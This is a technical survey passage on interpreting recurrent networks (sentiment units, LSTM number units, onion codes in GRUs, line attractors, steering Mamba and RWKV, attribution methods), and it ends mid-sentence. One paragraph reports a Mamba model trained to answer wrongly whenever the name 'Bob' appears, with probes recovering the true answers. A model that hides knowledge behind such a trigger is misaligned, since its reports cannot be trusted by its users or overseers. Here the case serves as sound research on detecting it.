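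Donnelly and Roegiest also trained a classifier on each of 1,000 random sets of 100 units, and most of these classifiers beat the sentiment unit. Only about one in forty such sets would include that unit, so its presence cannot explain the result. Still, it is unusual for one unit to nearly match a hundred typical ones. When they trained the network again from scratch, a strongly predictive unit appeared again, with the opposite sign, so the 2017 result was not an accident of one training run. It was a mistake, though, to infer from the strength of one unit that the others could add little.

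Adding a single word to the end of each test review confirmed the suspicion about endings. "Wonderful" reduced the full classifier's accuracy on the Stanford data from 91.76% to 52.17%, and "Terrible" reduced it to 72.16%. One extra word hardly affected accuracy on the long IMDB reviews, but ten positive words reduced it to 50.30%. A classifier that averaged the cell states over the whole review kept an accuracy of 89.73% in the same test. The final state therefore gives great weight to the last words, which is a drawback in a summary of a review.

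In the removal test, Donnelly and Roegiest deleted the unit only from the classifier's inputs, so the LSTM still used it while processing the review. At every step the unit's value enters the gates and candidate values of the other units, and some of the sentiment found in them may have come from it. Testing whether the network needs the unit would require holding it at zero while the LSTM processes the text, training a new classifier on the resulting states, and measuring how much worse the network predicts the next byte.

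### Grammatical number

In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz and colleagues switched off units in an LSTM trained on Wikipedia, which had two layers of 650 units. They tested whether the network gave a higher probability to the correct form of a verb than to the wrong one. In "the boys near the car greet the guy", the network has to retain the plural number of "boys" while it processes the singular "car". They built 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns, then repeated the test with each of the 1,300 units set to zero in turn.

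Two units had exceptional effects. These are some of the accuracies in per cent, where a dash marks a fall of less than ten points:

| Test sentences | Intact network | Without unit 776 | Without unit 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| the boy greets the guy | 100 | – | – |
| the boy near the cars greets the guy | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| the boys near the car greet the guy | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| the boys near the car kindly greet the guy | 99.2 | 63.7 | – |
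| Sentences from a natural corpus | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy. Unit 776 matters only when the subject is plural and unit 988 only when it is singular, so general damage to the network isn't the explanation. Lakretz and colleagues also replicated the main results in networks trained from different starting weights.

Lakretz and colleagues then traced how the network controls the two number units. Unit 1150 stays positive from the subject to the verb and drops sharply afterwards. It has unusually strong connections to both number units, positive to their forget gates and negative to their input gates. While unit 1150 is active, it therefore pushes the number units to keep their contents and ignore new nouns. This is much closer to a mechanism than a coloured plot is, although the account of unit 1150 rests on its activity and weights. When they zeroed units one at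 a time, only zeroing 776 or 988 consistently reduced accuracy on the harder sentences to about chance.

In short sentences, no single unit was necessary. Other units also encode number, but only that of the most recent noun, so after "the boys near the car" they indicate a singular. Zeroing ten of these short-range units together reduced accuracy on the easy sentences, compared with zeroing 1,000 random sets of ten. So whether a unit is necessary depends on the task, because the network has a backup for agreement between neighbouring words but not across an intervening noun. The same may be true of sentiment, and a test of the sentiment unit would need reviews in which the evidence comes early and other text follows.

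Some classifiers show a similar pattern. *What Part of the Neural Network Does This?* (2019) measured how strongly each unit of an LSTM specialises in particular labels. Dropping an arbitrary unit had little effect on overall accuracy, but dropping the specialised units made the network clearly worse on their labels.

### Must a concept lie along a direction?

A network can represent a concept along a direction that mixes many units, and then no single unit has to stand out. Radford and colleagues thought that LSTM gates might encourage storing a concept in a single unit, because each gate acts on one coordinate at a time, but they left the question open. *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* found that in several transformers one direction captures most of the difference between positive and negative text, and interventions confirmed that the models use this direction.

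*Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (Csordás, Manning and colleagues, 2024) reports a counterexample, in GRUs, to the assumption in much interpretability research that networks represent every concept as a direction. The GRUs read up to nine random tokens from an alphabet of 30 and then had to repeat them in order. Those with between 48 and 1,024 units all learned the task, repeating at least 95% of sequences without error.

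The smallest networks store a token's position as a magnitude. Take an alphabet of two tokens, with a represented by (1, 0) and b by (0, 1), and multiply the tokens in the first, second and third positions by 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence "a b b" then gives the state

```
1 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 1) + 0.01 × (0, 1) = (1, 0.11)
```

The largest entry belongs to a, so the network outputs a. It receives this output as its next input and subtracts it, which leaves (0, 0.11). The entry for b is now the largest, so the network outputs b. Subtracting 0.1 × (0, 1) leaves (0, 0.01), and the network outputs b again. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion representation because the network has to peel off each layer to reach the one below.

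No linear read-out can identify the middle token in this example. The two entries always add up to 1.11, so all eight possible states lie on one line, and the second entry gives their order along it:

| Sequence | aaa | aab | aba | abb | baa | bab | bba | bbb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second entry | 0 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1 | 1.01 | 1.1 | 1.11 |
| Middle token | a | a | b | b | a | a | b | b |

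The middle token alternates a, b, a, b, so no single threshold separates the two cases. All the information is present, just as a decimal number contains its second digit.

Csordás and colleagues reached this explanation after two others had failed. They first looked for a separate linear subspace (a set of directions) for each position. They learned a rotation of the final state, assigned the rotated coordinates to positions, replaced some of them with values from another sequence, and checked whether the GRU then produced the intended mixture of the two. Next they tried subspaces for pairs of neighbouring tokens. For the onion hypothesis they learned a vector e for each token and a scale s_j for each position j, and replaced one token with another by computing

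```
h' = h + s_j ⊙ (e_new - e_old)
```

These are the shares of interventions that produced the intended output:

| Hypothesis | 48 units | 64 units | 128 units | 256 units | 512 units | 1,024 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A subspace for each position | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| A subspace for each pair of tokens | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Onion | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

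Csordás and colleagues tested whether their search for subspaces was too weak by running it on equally small networks trained without feeding their outputs back in, where it succeeded. The update gates provide separate evidence. In a 64-unit network, the gates all close together gradually as the sequence goes on, which produces the shrinking scales. In a 1,024-unit network, the gates of different units close sharply at different positions, so each position gets its own coordinates.

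The onion edits also work on the large networks, which have linear codes, so their success does not prove that a network relies on magnitudes. The argument that the small networks do so also depends on the failure of the linear searches. Probes, including non-linear ones, also failed on the 64-unit networks unless they decoded one token at a time and fed each result back in. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a state lacks information.

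The network probably uses the onion code because its state is too small to give each combination of position and token its own perpendicular direction. Nine positions and 30 tokens make 270 combinations, but a state with 64 entries has at most 64 perpendicular directions. The onion code needs only 30 directions. Its serious drawback is that the network can retrieve items only in a fixed order. Csordás and colleagues did not test the code outside this artificial task, and it is unclear whether larger language models use anything similar. The overall sentiment of a review is a single graded quantity, so there is much less need to store it this way.

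### Steering Mamba and RWKV

If a behaviour does lie along a direction, adding that direction to the activations should change the behaviour. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested this on Mamba and RWKV, two families of recurrent language models. They used contrastive activation addition, a method developed for transformers. It starts from pairs of answers to the same two-choice question, one showing a behaviour and one showing its opposite, and computes

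```
v  = mean(h | behaviour) - mean(h | opposite)
h' = h + m v
```

Here h is the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds to at each token. The multiplier m, usually between -3 and 3, sets the strength and sign of the push. The seven behaviours included refusal, sycophancy and survival instinct.

The effects were modest. In the Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, the largest change in the probability of a behaviour was 0.15, compared with 0.2 in a similar transformer trained on the same data. Sycophancy and refusal hardly changed. These figures come from whichever layer gave the largest effect, so they overstate the effect at a typical layer.

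Paulo and colleagues also computed v from the recurrent state that Mamba and RWKV carry between tokens. Adding v to the state changed behaviour too, but steering both the state and the residual stream had less effect than the two separate effects added together, probably because changes to the residual stream already reach the state. In RWKV, a single addition just before the reply was enough to turn a story about dogs into French, since the state carries the change forward. The paper presents such stories as selected examples and gives no success rate.

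Probing worked about as well in Mamba as in transformers. Paulo and colleagues trained Mamba to give wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then trained probes on easy questions that mentioned "Alice" instead. On hard "Bob" questions, the best probe ranked a true answer above a false one 78% of the time, compared with 75% for the same method in the transformer. The probe performed at chance on two of the arithmetic tasks. On one of these, Mamba did poorly even with "Alice" in the prompt, so it may not have learned the answers.

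Later work has made steering vectors look less dependable. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that their effects vary widely between behaviours and can be counterproductive. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) looks for a way to predict these effects from how well the activations for a behaviour separate from those for its opposite.

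Better performance after an edit does not show that the edited activations represent a concept. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gain of 8.27% over six benchmarks from multiplying selected activations in Mamba and related models by two or five. In the Mamba model with 130 million parameters, Mohan and colleagues selected 668 of 768 "activation subspaces". Scaling 87% of the candidates is more like amplifying the model's activations in general than adjusting a sentiment unit. Disrupting the selected subspaces also made the model worse at all nine kinds of fact they tested, from capitals to record labels.

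Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, directly compared reading and steering in three generations of Mamba. They found a direction for each word by measuring how small changes in an activation affect the model's final layer, averaged over 1,000 prompts. In Mamba-2, directions in the recurrent state revealed the intermediate steps of a problem better than directions in the residual stream on all six kinds of task. On order-of-operations problems, the recurrent state scored 0.795 and the residual stream 0.460, where 1 is perfect.

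To replace one concept with another, they moved the activation x from the old concept's direction a towards the new one's direction b:

```
x' = x + |x·a| (b - a)
```

The absolute value keeps the edit from pushing the wrong way when x·a is negative. In all five models that Wang and Reid tested with both methods, the edit made the model more likely to name the new concept than an earlier method did. But the models often failed to reason with the new concept. If a question depends on an unstated country, changing that country from Brazil to Mexico should change the language in the answer to Spanish. On such two-step questions, the edited models often output the new concept, here "Mexico", instead of the answer that follows from it.

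## How does a recurrent network add up sentiment word by word?

A network that classifies reviews by sentiment must keep a running total of the evidence, which it can spread over many units instead of storing in one sentiment unit. To find this total, researchers treat the network as a dynamical system, a rule that turns each state into the next. They search for states that would not change without new input, then work out how quickly a push away from them fades. In networks trained on sentiment, these states form a line, and position along the line acts as the total. Words such as "not" instead briefly change how the network responds to the words that follow.

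### Finding the states that barely move

David Sussillo and Omri Barak set out the method in *Opening the black box* (2013). Write the network's update as h_t = F(h_(t-1), x_t). A fixed point is a state that the update leaves unchanged for some constant input, usually zero. To find one, a computer takes a state that the network visited while reading real text and adjusts it, leaving the weights alone, to reduce

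```
q(h) = (1/N) |h - F(h, 0)|²
```

where N is the number of units. Repeating this from many starting states gives a map of the fixed points. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, accepted any state with q below 10^-8. A typical unit changes by less than 0.0001 per step at such a state, so some of these points do drift, but too slowly to matter within one review.

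The next step is to replace the update near a fixed point h* with a linear approximation:

```
Δh_t ≈ J_rec Δh_(t-1) + J_inp x_t
```

Here Δh is the displacement from h*. The recurrent Jacobian, J_rec, is a matrix that gives how much a small change in each unit's current value changes each unit's next value. The input Jacobian, J_inp, does the same for small changes in the input.

The last step is to compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of J_rec. A displacement along an eigenvector keeps its direction, and each step multiplies it by the eigenvalue λ. Half the displacement is gone after one step if λ is 0.5, but it lasts for many steps if λ is close to 1. A complex eigenvalue also makes the displacement rotate, and the absolute value of the eigenvalue sets the rate of decay.

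A network with a single unit shows how an eigenvalue becomes a length of memory. Let w(x_t) be the push from the word at step t:

```
h_t = r h_(t-1) + w(x_t)
h_T = w(x_T) + r w(x_(T-1)) + r² w(x_(T-2)) + ...
```

After k further steps, a word's push has shrunk to r^k of its original size. Setting r^k equal to e^(-k/τ) gives the time constant τ = -1/ln r, the number of steps after which 37% of the push remains. The last column below uses 175 words, the average length of a review in the Yelp data that Maheswaranathan and colleagues used.

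| r | Time constant (steps) | Left after 20 words | Left after 175 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 12% | practically nothing |
| 0.99 | 99.5 | 82% | 17% |
| 0.999 | 999.5 | 98% | 84% |
| 1 | infinite | 100% | 100% |

If r is below 1, the only fixed point is 0, because any other value shrinks when no words arrive. If r equals 1, every value is a fixed point and h is an exact running total. The equivalent in a network with many units is a line attractor, a line of fixed points (in practice, nearly fixed points). The state returns to the line if something pushes it off, but stays at its new position when a word moves it along the line.

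In the linear approximation, the effect of a word x on the state k steps later is a sum over all the eigenvectors u_1, u_2 and so on:

```
λ_1^k (ℓ_1 · J_inp x) u_1 + λ_2^k (ℓ_2 · J_inp x) u_2 + ...
```

Each left eigenvector ℓ_a of J_rec measures how much of the word's effect on the hidden state is along direction u_a. If only λ_1 is close to 1, the other terms soon vanish, leaving the one-unit case with ℓ_1 · J_inp x in place of w(x).

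### A line attractor in sentiment networks

Maheswaranathan and colleagues applied this method to four architectures: the plain recurrent network, the LSTM, the GRU and the update gate RNN, a simpler design with a single gate. They trained each on 500,000 Yelp reviews, on 50,000 strongly positive or negative IMDB film reviews, and on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, which has 11,855 sentences from film reviews. For comparison they trained a bag-of-words model, which gives each word a fixed weight and adds the weights up, ignoring word order. These are the test accuracies in per cent:

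| Model | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Plain network | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update gate RNN | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

The gated networks clearly beat the bag of words only on Yelp, by about two points. On IMDB, every recurrent network did worse than the bag of words. Most of what these networks do could therefore be simple addition, and the analysis of their states supports this.

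In their main example, the LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the hidden states over 1,000 test reviews. The states of an untrained LSTM spread over many more directions. The trained LSTM's state began near the middle of the small region it occupied, then moved towards one end as it read positive words and towards the other as it read negative ones.

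A line attractor should keep the network's state almost still when no words arrive. Maheswaranathan and colleagues started the network from states it had visited, gave it no input, and found that its state nearly stopped changing within a few steps. They then located about 500 fixed points, which lay along a nearly one-dimensional curve. The curve ran in the same direction as the output weights, so any movement along it changes the network's sentiment output.

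At these fixed points, the slowest direction had a time constant of about 1,000 words, the next two had time constants of about 100 words, and the rest were faster. The average review is 175 words long, so only a few directions can carry information from its beginning to its end. The slowest direction ran along the curve of fixed points, as a line attractor requires.

To measure the effect of individual words, the researchers used the weights of a bag-of-words classifier to choose strongly positive, strongly negative and neutral words, then computed ℓ_1 · J_inp x for each. Positive and negative words gave values of opposite sign, and neutral words gave values near zero. This held at all the fixed points, so "delicious" adds a similar amount whether the review so far has been positive or negative. The other architectures and datasets gave similar results, although the plain network trained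 on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

#### How well the linear model reproduces the network

The researchers compared the LSTM's next state with the one predicted by the linear approximation at the nearest fixed point. The error was about 10% of the length of the state vector. This is small for one step, but the errors accumulate when the linear model runs on its own output, and its path soon diverges from the network's. The linear model was a much less accurate classifier than the LSTM.

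The poor accuracy probably comes from accumulated approximation error. Linear updates themselves are not too weak for the task, since a linear model trained directly on the reviews was only about 3% less accurate than the LSTM. The linear surrogate can describe what one word does at one point in a review, but it cannot replace the network over a whole review.

The line attractor also does not explain why the gated networks beat the bag of words on Yelp. A total that adds the same amount for "good" in every context cannot distinguish "good" from "not good". Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspected that the networks had an additional mechanism for negation, and two of them looked for it the following year.

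### How "not" and "extremely" change the next words

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, first tested whether the networks use word order. Shuffling the words in the Yelp test reviews lowered the gated networks' accuracy by about four points, to near the level of a bag-of-words model. It did not change the accuracy of the plain network, which was no better than the bag-of-words model even before shuffling.

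They then built a toy language in which the right answer was known at every step. Its ordinary words are worth -2, -1, 0, 1 or 2. "Extremely" doubles the value of the next word, and "not" reverses the sign of the next four. A GRU read random sequences of 50 words and had to output the total so far:

| Word | good | extremely | good | not | the | bad | awful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual value | +1 | – | +1 | – | 0 | -1 | -2 |
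| Value here | +1 | – | +2 | – | 0 | +1 | +2 |
| Total | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Ordinary words moved the trained GRU's state along a line attractor. "Extremely" pushed the state off the line for one step, and "not" pushed it off for four. The input Jacobian was different away from the line, so the same word changed the sentiment total by a different amount. After "not", for example, "bad" raised the total. When the researchers erased the part of the displacement that lay along one fast-decaying direction, "extremely" stopped affecting "bad". Erasing the part along a different pair of directions removed the effect of "not".

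#### Modifiers in real reviews

Modifier words are not labelled in real text, so Maheswaranathan and Sussillo measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the input Jacobian of their best GRU, trained on Yelp. They kept the words whose effect exceeded a threshold. These included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", but also "two", "worst" and "poisoning", so the list does not match a single grammatical category.

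Both "not" and "extremely" pushed the GRU's state off the line, and it returned over five to ten steps. The researchers measured how each modifier changed the network's response to 100 positive and 100 negative words before the state returned. "Extremely" strengthened the response to both kinds of word, "not" made the response to positive words more negative and to negative words more positive, and "the" had almost no effect.

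The researchers removed the part of each modifier's displacement that lay along the line attractor, and two directions accounted for 96.2% of the variance in what remained. In the plane they span, negators such as "never" lay on one side and intensifiers such as "very" on the other. Displacements faded with an average time constant of 2.6 words in one direction and 4.3 in the other. The paper describes modifiers as acting over tens of words in one place and over a few words in another. The time constants are more consistent with a few words, since even the slower displacement loses 90% of its size after ten words.

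The faster direction also handles some set phrases. Words such as "zero" and "five" push the state in this direction, which strongly changes the network's response to "stars". The network can therefore treat "zero stars" and "five stars" differently without changing how it responds to later words.

For all the modifiers together, a short formula describes how the input Jacobian depends on the state:

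```
J_inp(h) ≈ J_inp(h*) + ((h - h*) · m_1) A_1 + ((h - h*) · m_2) A_2 + ...
```

Each m is a direction off the line, and each A is a fixed matrix that gives the change in the response to every word when the state moves in that direction. One term reproduced 83% of the variation in the Jacobian, two reproduced 96%, and three reproduced 98%.

To test whether the GRU relies on these directions, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo erased the three main ones from its state at every step. The network could still add up ordinary words, but its predictions for "awesome", "not awesome" and "extremely awesome" became nearly the same. Accuracy on the whole test set fell about as much as it did when they shuffled the words, while erasing three random directions barely changed it. This is strong evidence that the network uses the modifier directions, and that they account for most of what it gains from word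 order.

An LSTM gave similar results. The plain network had no clear modifier directions. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of training it, since it could in principle use the same mechanism.

#### The start and end of a review

The GRU starts each review from a learned state that lies far from the line attractor. This state affects later words much as "extremely" does, so the network gives extra weight to the opening of a review. Erasing the two modifier directions from the starting state lowered test accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, or 68 reviews.

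Words near the end also count for more, for a different reason. A positive or negative word has a large initial effect on the output, which shrinks to its lasting value over the next 50 words or so. If the review ends before then, the final output includes some of the temporary effect. This temporary effect comes from two directions with time constants of about 7 and 20 words. Adding 50 blank tokens to each review, which gave the effect time to fade, lowered test accuracy by only 0.05 points, or 20 reviews. Donnelly and Roegiest found a much larger effect of final words in the network with the sentiment unit, but mainly on short texts and with a classifier trained separately from the network.

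#### Adding the same effects to a bag of words

If these effects explain the GRU's advantage, a bag of words that includes them should catch up with it. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo built a series of such models. With one set of modifier weights, the score of a review is

```
score = b + Σ_t ( β(x_t) + c_t β_mod(x_t) )
c_t   = sum of α_m e^(-s/τ_m) over the modifiers m before word t
```

β(x_t) is the word's ordinary weight and β_mod(x_t) is the weight that a modifier brings into play. The distance from the modifier to the word is s, and each modifier has its own strength α_m and time constant τ_m. The full model has 400 modifiers, three sets of modifier weights, and further weights for the start and end of the review.

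Suppose "good" has an ordinary weight of 1 and a modifier weight of -2.5, and "not" has a strength of 1 and a time constant of 4.3. In "not good", c_t is e^(-1/4.3), or 0.79, so "good" contributes 1 - 2.5 × 0.79 = -0.98. With four words between "not" and "good", c_t falls to 0.31 and "good" contributes +0.22.

These are some of the test accuracies, in per cent:

| Model | Yelp | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
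| Bag of words | 93.57 | 89.47 |
| With start and end effects | 94.37 | 89.60 |
| With modifiers | 95.40 | 90.68 |
| With modifiers, start and end effects | 95.63 | 90.75 |
| GRU | 95.84 | 89.63 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 91.59 |

On Yelp, the full model recovers about 90% of the GRU's lead over the plain bag of words, and most of the gain comes from the modifiers. On IMDB, it beats the GRU but recovers only 60% of the LSTM's lead. The LSTM's IMDB score is nearly five points higher than in the 2019 paper, so small differences between models on these reviews are hard to interpret.

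These scores measure accuracy. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo do not report fidelity, which is how often the extended model and the GRU make the same prediction. The extended model's form is easy to read, but the model is large, with six weights for each word in the vocabulary, or about 540,000 in all, compared with 90,000 for the plain bag of words. Erasing the GRU's modifier directions provides better evidence that the GRU itself works this way.

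### More than two classes

A network can weigh positive against negative along a single line, but a news classifier may have to choose between sport, finance and politics. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found that a network with N categories keeps N - 1 running totals, rather than the N they had expected.

The reason lies in how such a network turns its scores y_1, ..., y_N into probabilities:

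```
p_i = e^(y_i) / (e^(y_1) + ... + e^(y_N))
```

Adding the same number to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so scores of (5, 3, 2) and (4, 2, 1) give the same answer. Only the differences matter, and N scores have N - 1 independent differences. With three categories, the network can use three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another:

```
sport = (1, 0)    finance = (-0.5, 0.87)    politics = (-0.5, -0.87)
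```

These add up to zero, so one word from each category returns the state to where it was. Two sport words, one finance word and one politics word give (1, 0), the same as a single sport word.

Aitken and colleagues first tested this on artificial texts, in which each category has one evidence word and the label is the category whose word occurs most often. With three categories, more than 97% of the variance in the hidden states lay in a plane, where the states filled a triangle. Evidence words moved the state towards the matching corner, and neutral words hardly moved it. The fixed points also formed a triangle, with two slow directions lying in its plane. With N categories, for N up to ten, N - 1 dimensions held more than 95% of the variance. The general shape is a simplex, which is a line segment for two categories, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

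Networks trained on news articles and encyclopedia entries produced the same shapes, though less symmetrical. In a network that sorted news into three categories, the word "football" moved the hidden state a long way towards sport, by about the same amount wherever the state was.

In networks that predicted one to five stars, the states lay in a plane, rather than in four dimensions or along a single line from bad to good. For Yelp, two dimensions held more than 98% of the variance. One dimension roughly tracked how positive a word is and the other how intense it is. "Okay" therefore counts as evidence for three stars, and several uses of "poor" do not add up to "horrible". Artificial texts reproduced these dynamics only when their words differed in intensity as well as sentiment.

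If a text can have any of N labels at once, the network makes N separate yes-or-no decisions and must keep N totals. Aitken and colleagues trained networks to tag texts for admiration and approval and found that the hidden states occupied two dimensions, as expected. In an artificial version of the task, the states filled a square.

Word counts in the training data predicted these shapes before any training. The researchers counted how often each word occurred in each class and used singular value decomposition, a relative of principal component analysis, to find how many dimensions captured most of the variation in the counts. For star ratings, two dimensions captured more than 95%. How closely a trained network matches the prediction depends on the training settings, since a strong penalty on large weights can remove dimensions and a weak one can add them. With the emotion tags, the researchers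 also had to balance the texts across labels before the real network matched the artificial one.

### Intent detection

A voice assistant must decide whether "Play twenties on Groove Shark" is a request for music, a weather forecast or something else. Sanchez-Karhunen, Quesada-Moreno and Gutiérrez-Naranjo studied this task in *Interpretation of the Intent Detection Problem as Dynamics in a Low-dimensional Space* (2024), using SNIPS, a set of 14,484 requests spread evenly over seven intents. They extended the work to a less balanced dataset in *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026).

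The networks often used fewer than the six dimensions expected for seven categories. With 20 units, four dimensions covered 95% of the variance in the GRU and the plain network, and five did in the LSTM. The number changed with the sizes of the layers, and networks with fewer than six dimensions could be just as accurate. Four dimensions are enough because the correct direction can give the highest score even when the seven directions are not equally far apart.

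At the end of each request, the states did form seven clusters, each lying close to the direction of the output weights for its intent. The fixed points did not match them. Where Aitken and colleagues had found a continuous surface of nearly fixed points, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues found a handful of isolated ones:

| Network | Units | Stable points | Saddle points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 10 | 5 | 16 |
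| Plain | 16 | 4 | 9 |
| GRU | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| GRU | 16 | 3 | 4 |

A saddle point attracts the state from some directions and repels it in others. The network has only three to five stable points for seven intents, so it cannot have a separate one for each intent. Networks that imitate a hidden Markov model also lack an attractor for each discrete state.

The length of the texts may explain the difference. A request such as "What is the weather forecast for Garrison" has seven words, so the network can produce its answer before its state settles. A total that decays with a time constant of 20 words keeps 70% of its value after seven, and making it last longer would do little to reduce the training error. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues leave the role of the fixed points to later work. Padding the requests with blank tokens would show whether the seven clusters merge when the network has time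 to settle.

#### What happens to rare intents

The 2026 study added ATIS, a set of air travel questions, 74% of which ask about flights. A GRU with 64 units reached 93.7% accuracy on the 16 intents with both training and test examples. Its states needed nine dimensions rather than fifteen. The common intents formed clear clusters, but most of the rare ones overlapped in one dense region.

To explain the errors, Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues measured two things for each intent. The silhouette score, from -1 to 1, says how well its final states separate from those of other intents. Alignment is the cosine of the angle between the centre of its states and its output weights, where 1 means the same direction. F1 combines the share of an intent's examples that the network finds with the share of its guesses that are right. Four intents illustrate the main patterns:

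| Intent | Training examples | Test examples | F1 | Silhouette | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | 3,666 | 632 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| Aircraft | 81 | 9 | 0.71 | -0.13 | 0.91 |
| Flight number | 12 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Meal | 6 | 6 | 0.00 | -0.21 | 0.38 |

The network fails at "meal" because it neither groups the hidden states nor aligns the output weights with them. It groups the states for flight-number questions well but still misclassifies most of these questions, which Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues attribute to poorly aligned output weights. If they are right, the hidden state contains the answer but the output layer fails to use it.

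The evidence for this last pattern is weak. The network missed six of the eight flight-number questions in the test set, and no other intent clearly fits the pattern. Alignment also doesn't measure the length of the output weights or the constant added to each score, either of which could favour common intents. Sanchez-Karhunen and colleagues could test their explanation by turning the flight-number weights towards the centre of the cluster and checking whether the network then classifies the six missed questions correctly.

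### Order and nesting

There is good evidence that recurrent networks keep a low-dimensional running total when classifying sentiment or topic. The total appears across several architectures and datasets, and its shape follows from what the task requires. There is also good evidence for short-lived modifiers, though it comes from fewer networks, all trained on sentiment. Results from intent detection suggest that networks can keep the total without a continuous line or surface of fixed points, at least when the texts are short.

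None of these studies tested a task that depends on nested structure, where a running total would not be enough. In text with two kinds of bracket, for example, the next closing bracket must be "]" after "( [" and ")" after "[ (". A network that only adds up a fixed contribution from each character reaches the same state in both cases, so it cannot predict which closing bracket comes next. Aitken and colleagues accept that addition alone cannot solve language modelling or translation, but suggest that networks may use it as one component among others.

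Modifiers make the network sensitive to word order, but the modifier effects found so far do not handle nesting. In the extended bag of words, the effects of several modifiers add up. With the weights used earlier, "good" contributes -0.98 in "not good". If "can't" acts like "not", "good" contributes about -1.97 in "can't say it's not good", although that sentence is milder than "not good". A modifier's effect also fades with distance, whether or not its clause has ended.

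A GRU might handle double negation better than this formula does, but the toy language could not test this. To keep the effects simple, Maheswaranathan and Sussillo did not allow a second "not" within four words of the first. Allowing it, and requiring the two to cancel, would show whether a network can combine modifiers or only add them.

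## Which words produced the network's verdict?

A running total describes how a network processes reviews in general. To explain its verdict on one review, researchers use attribution, which scores each word by how much it contributed to the output. A heat map colours the words by score, often red for words that support the verdict and blue for words that oppose it. The main methods for recurrent networks are gradient saliency, relevance propagation and contextual decomposition. They can give the same word very different scores, and no one test establishes which score is right.

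### Gradient saliency

Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, measured how strongly a class score S responds to small changes in the input. Each word enters the network as a vector x_t, and the saliency of its coordinate j is

```
| ∂S / ∂x_(t,j) |
```

Summing the squares of these derivatives gives one score for the whole word. The score is never negative, so it cannot show whether the word supports or opposes the verdict. A signed variant, gradient × input, multiplies each derivative by the value of its coordinate and sums the products.

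A word can contribute a lot to a score that is barely sensitive to small changes in it. Suppose the score is tanh(s), and "hate" alone sets s to -3. The score is then -0.995, and without "hate" it would be 0. But tanh is almost flat at -3, with a derivative of only 0.01, so "hate" gets a low saliency.

Li and colleagues found that saliency can miss the words behind a verdict. When they gave a plain recurrent network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the high saliencies all fell in the second clause. But the network classified the whole sentence as very negative and the second clause alone as positive, so it must have relied on the first clause. They concluded that the first derivatives used to measure saliency may be too rough an approximation for highly non-linear networks.

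### Relevance propagation through gates

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides the score itself among the words. It starts with the score at the output and works backwards, sharing out each unit's relevance among the units that fed into it. Arras, Montavon and colleagues (2017), in *Explaining Recurrent Neural Network Predictions in Sentiment Analysis*, extended the method to LSTMs and GRUs with a rule for gates:

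```
weighted sum   z_j = Σ_i z_i w_ij + b_j :   R_(i←j) = R_j × z_i w_ij / (z_j + ε sign(z_j))
gated product  z_j = gate × source      :   R_gate = 0,   R_source = R_j
```

R_j is the relevance of unit j, and R_(i←j) is the share that passes back to unit i. The small number ε prevents division by zero. The word scores add up to S, except for a little relevance that ε and the constants b_j absorb.

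An LSTM cell with an old value of 1 and a forget gate of 0.9 keeps 0.9. An input gate of 0.5 and a candidate of -0.6 add -0.3, so the new value is 0.6. If the new value has a relevance of 1.2, the old value receives 1.2 × 0.9/0.6 = 1.8, the candidate receives 1.2 × -0.3/0.6 = -0.6, and the two gates receive nothing. Arras and colleagues argue that the gates still count, because they already determined how much of each source reached the output. But a word that acts only by opening or closing a gate receives no relevance.

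Relevance scores for whole classes look more sensible than gradient saliencies. Over 2,210 test sentences from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, the words with the highest relevance for "very positive" included "funnier", "charm" and "gorgeous", while those with the highest gradient saliency included "broken-down", "lackadaisical" and "mournfully".

### Contextual decomposition

Murdoch, Liu and Yu (2018), in *Beyond Word Importance*, score phrases as well as words. For a chosen phrase, contextual decomposition splits both of the LSTM's vectors at every step:

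```
h_t = β_t + γ_t
c_t = β^c_t + γ^c_t
```

The β parts come from the phrase alone, and the γ parts come from everything else, including interactions between the phrase and other words. Multiplying the final β_T by the output weights gives the phrase's score.

The first difficulty is that each gate applies a curved function to a sum, and the effect of one term depends on the others. Murdoch and colleagues add the terms in every possible order and average the change that each one makes. With two terms, the share of y_1 is

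```
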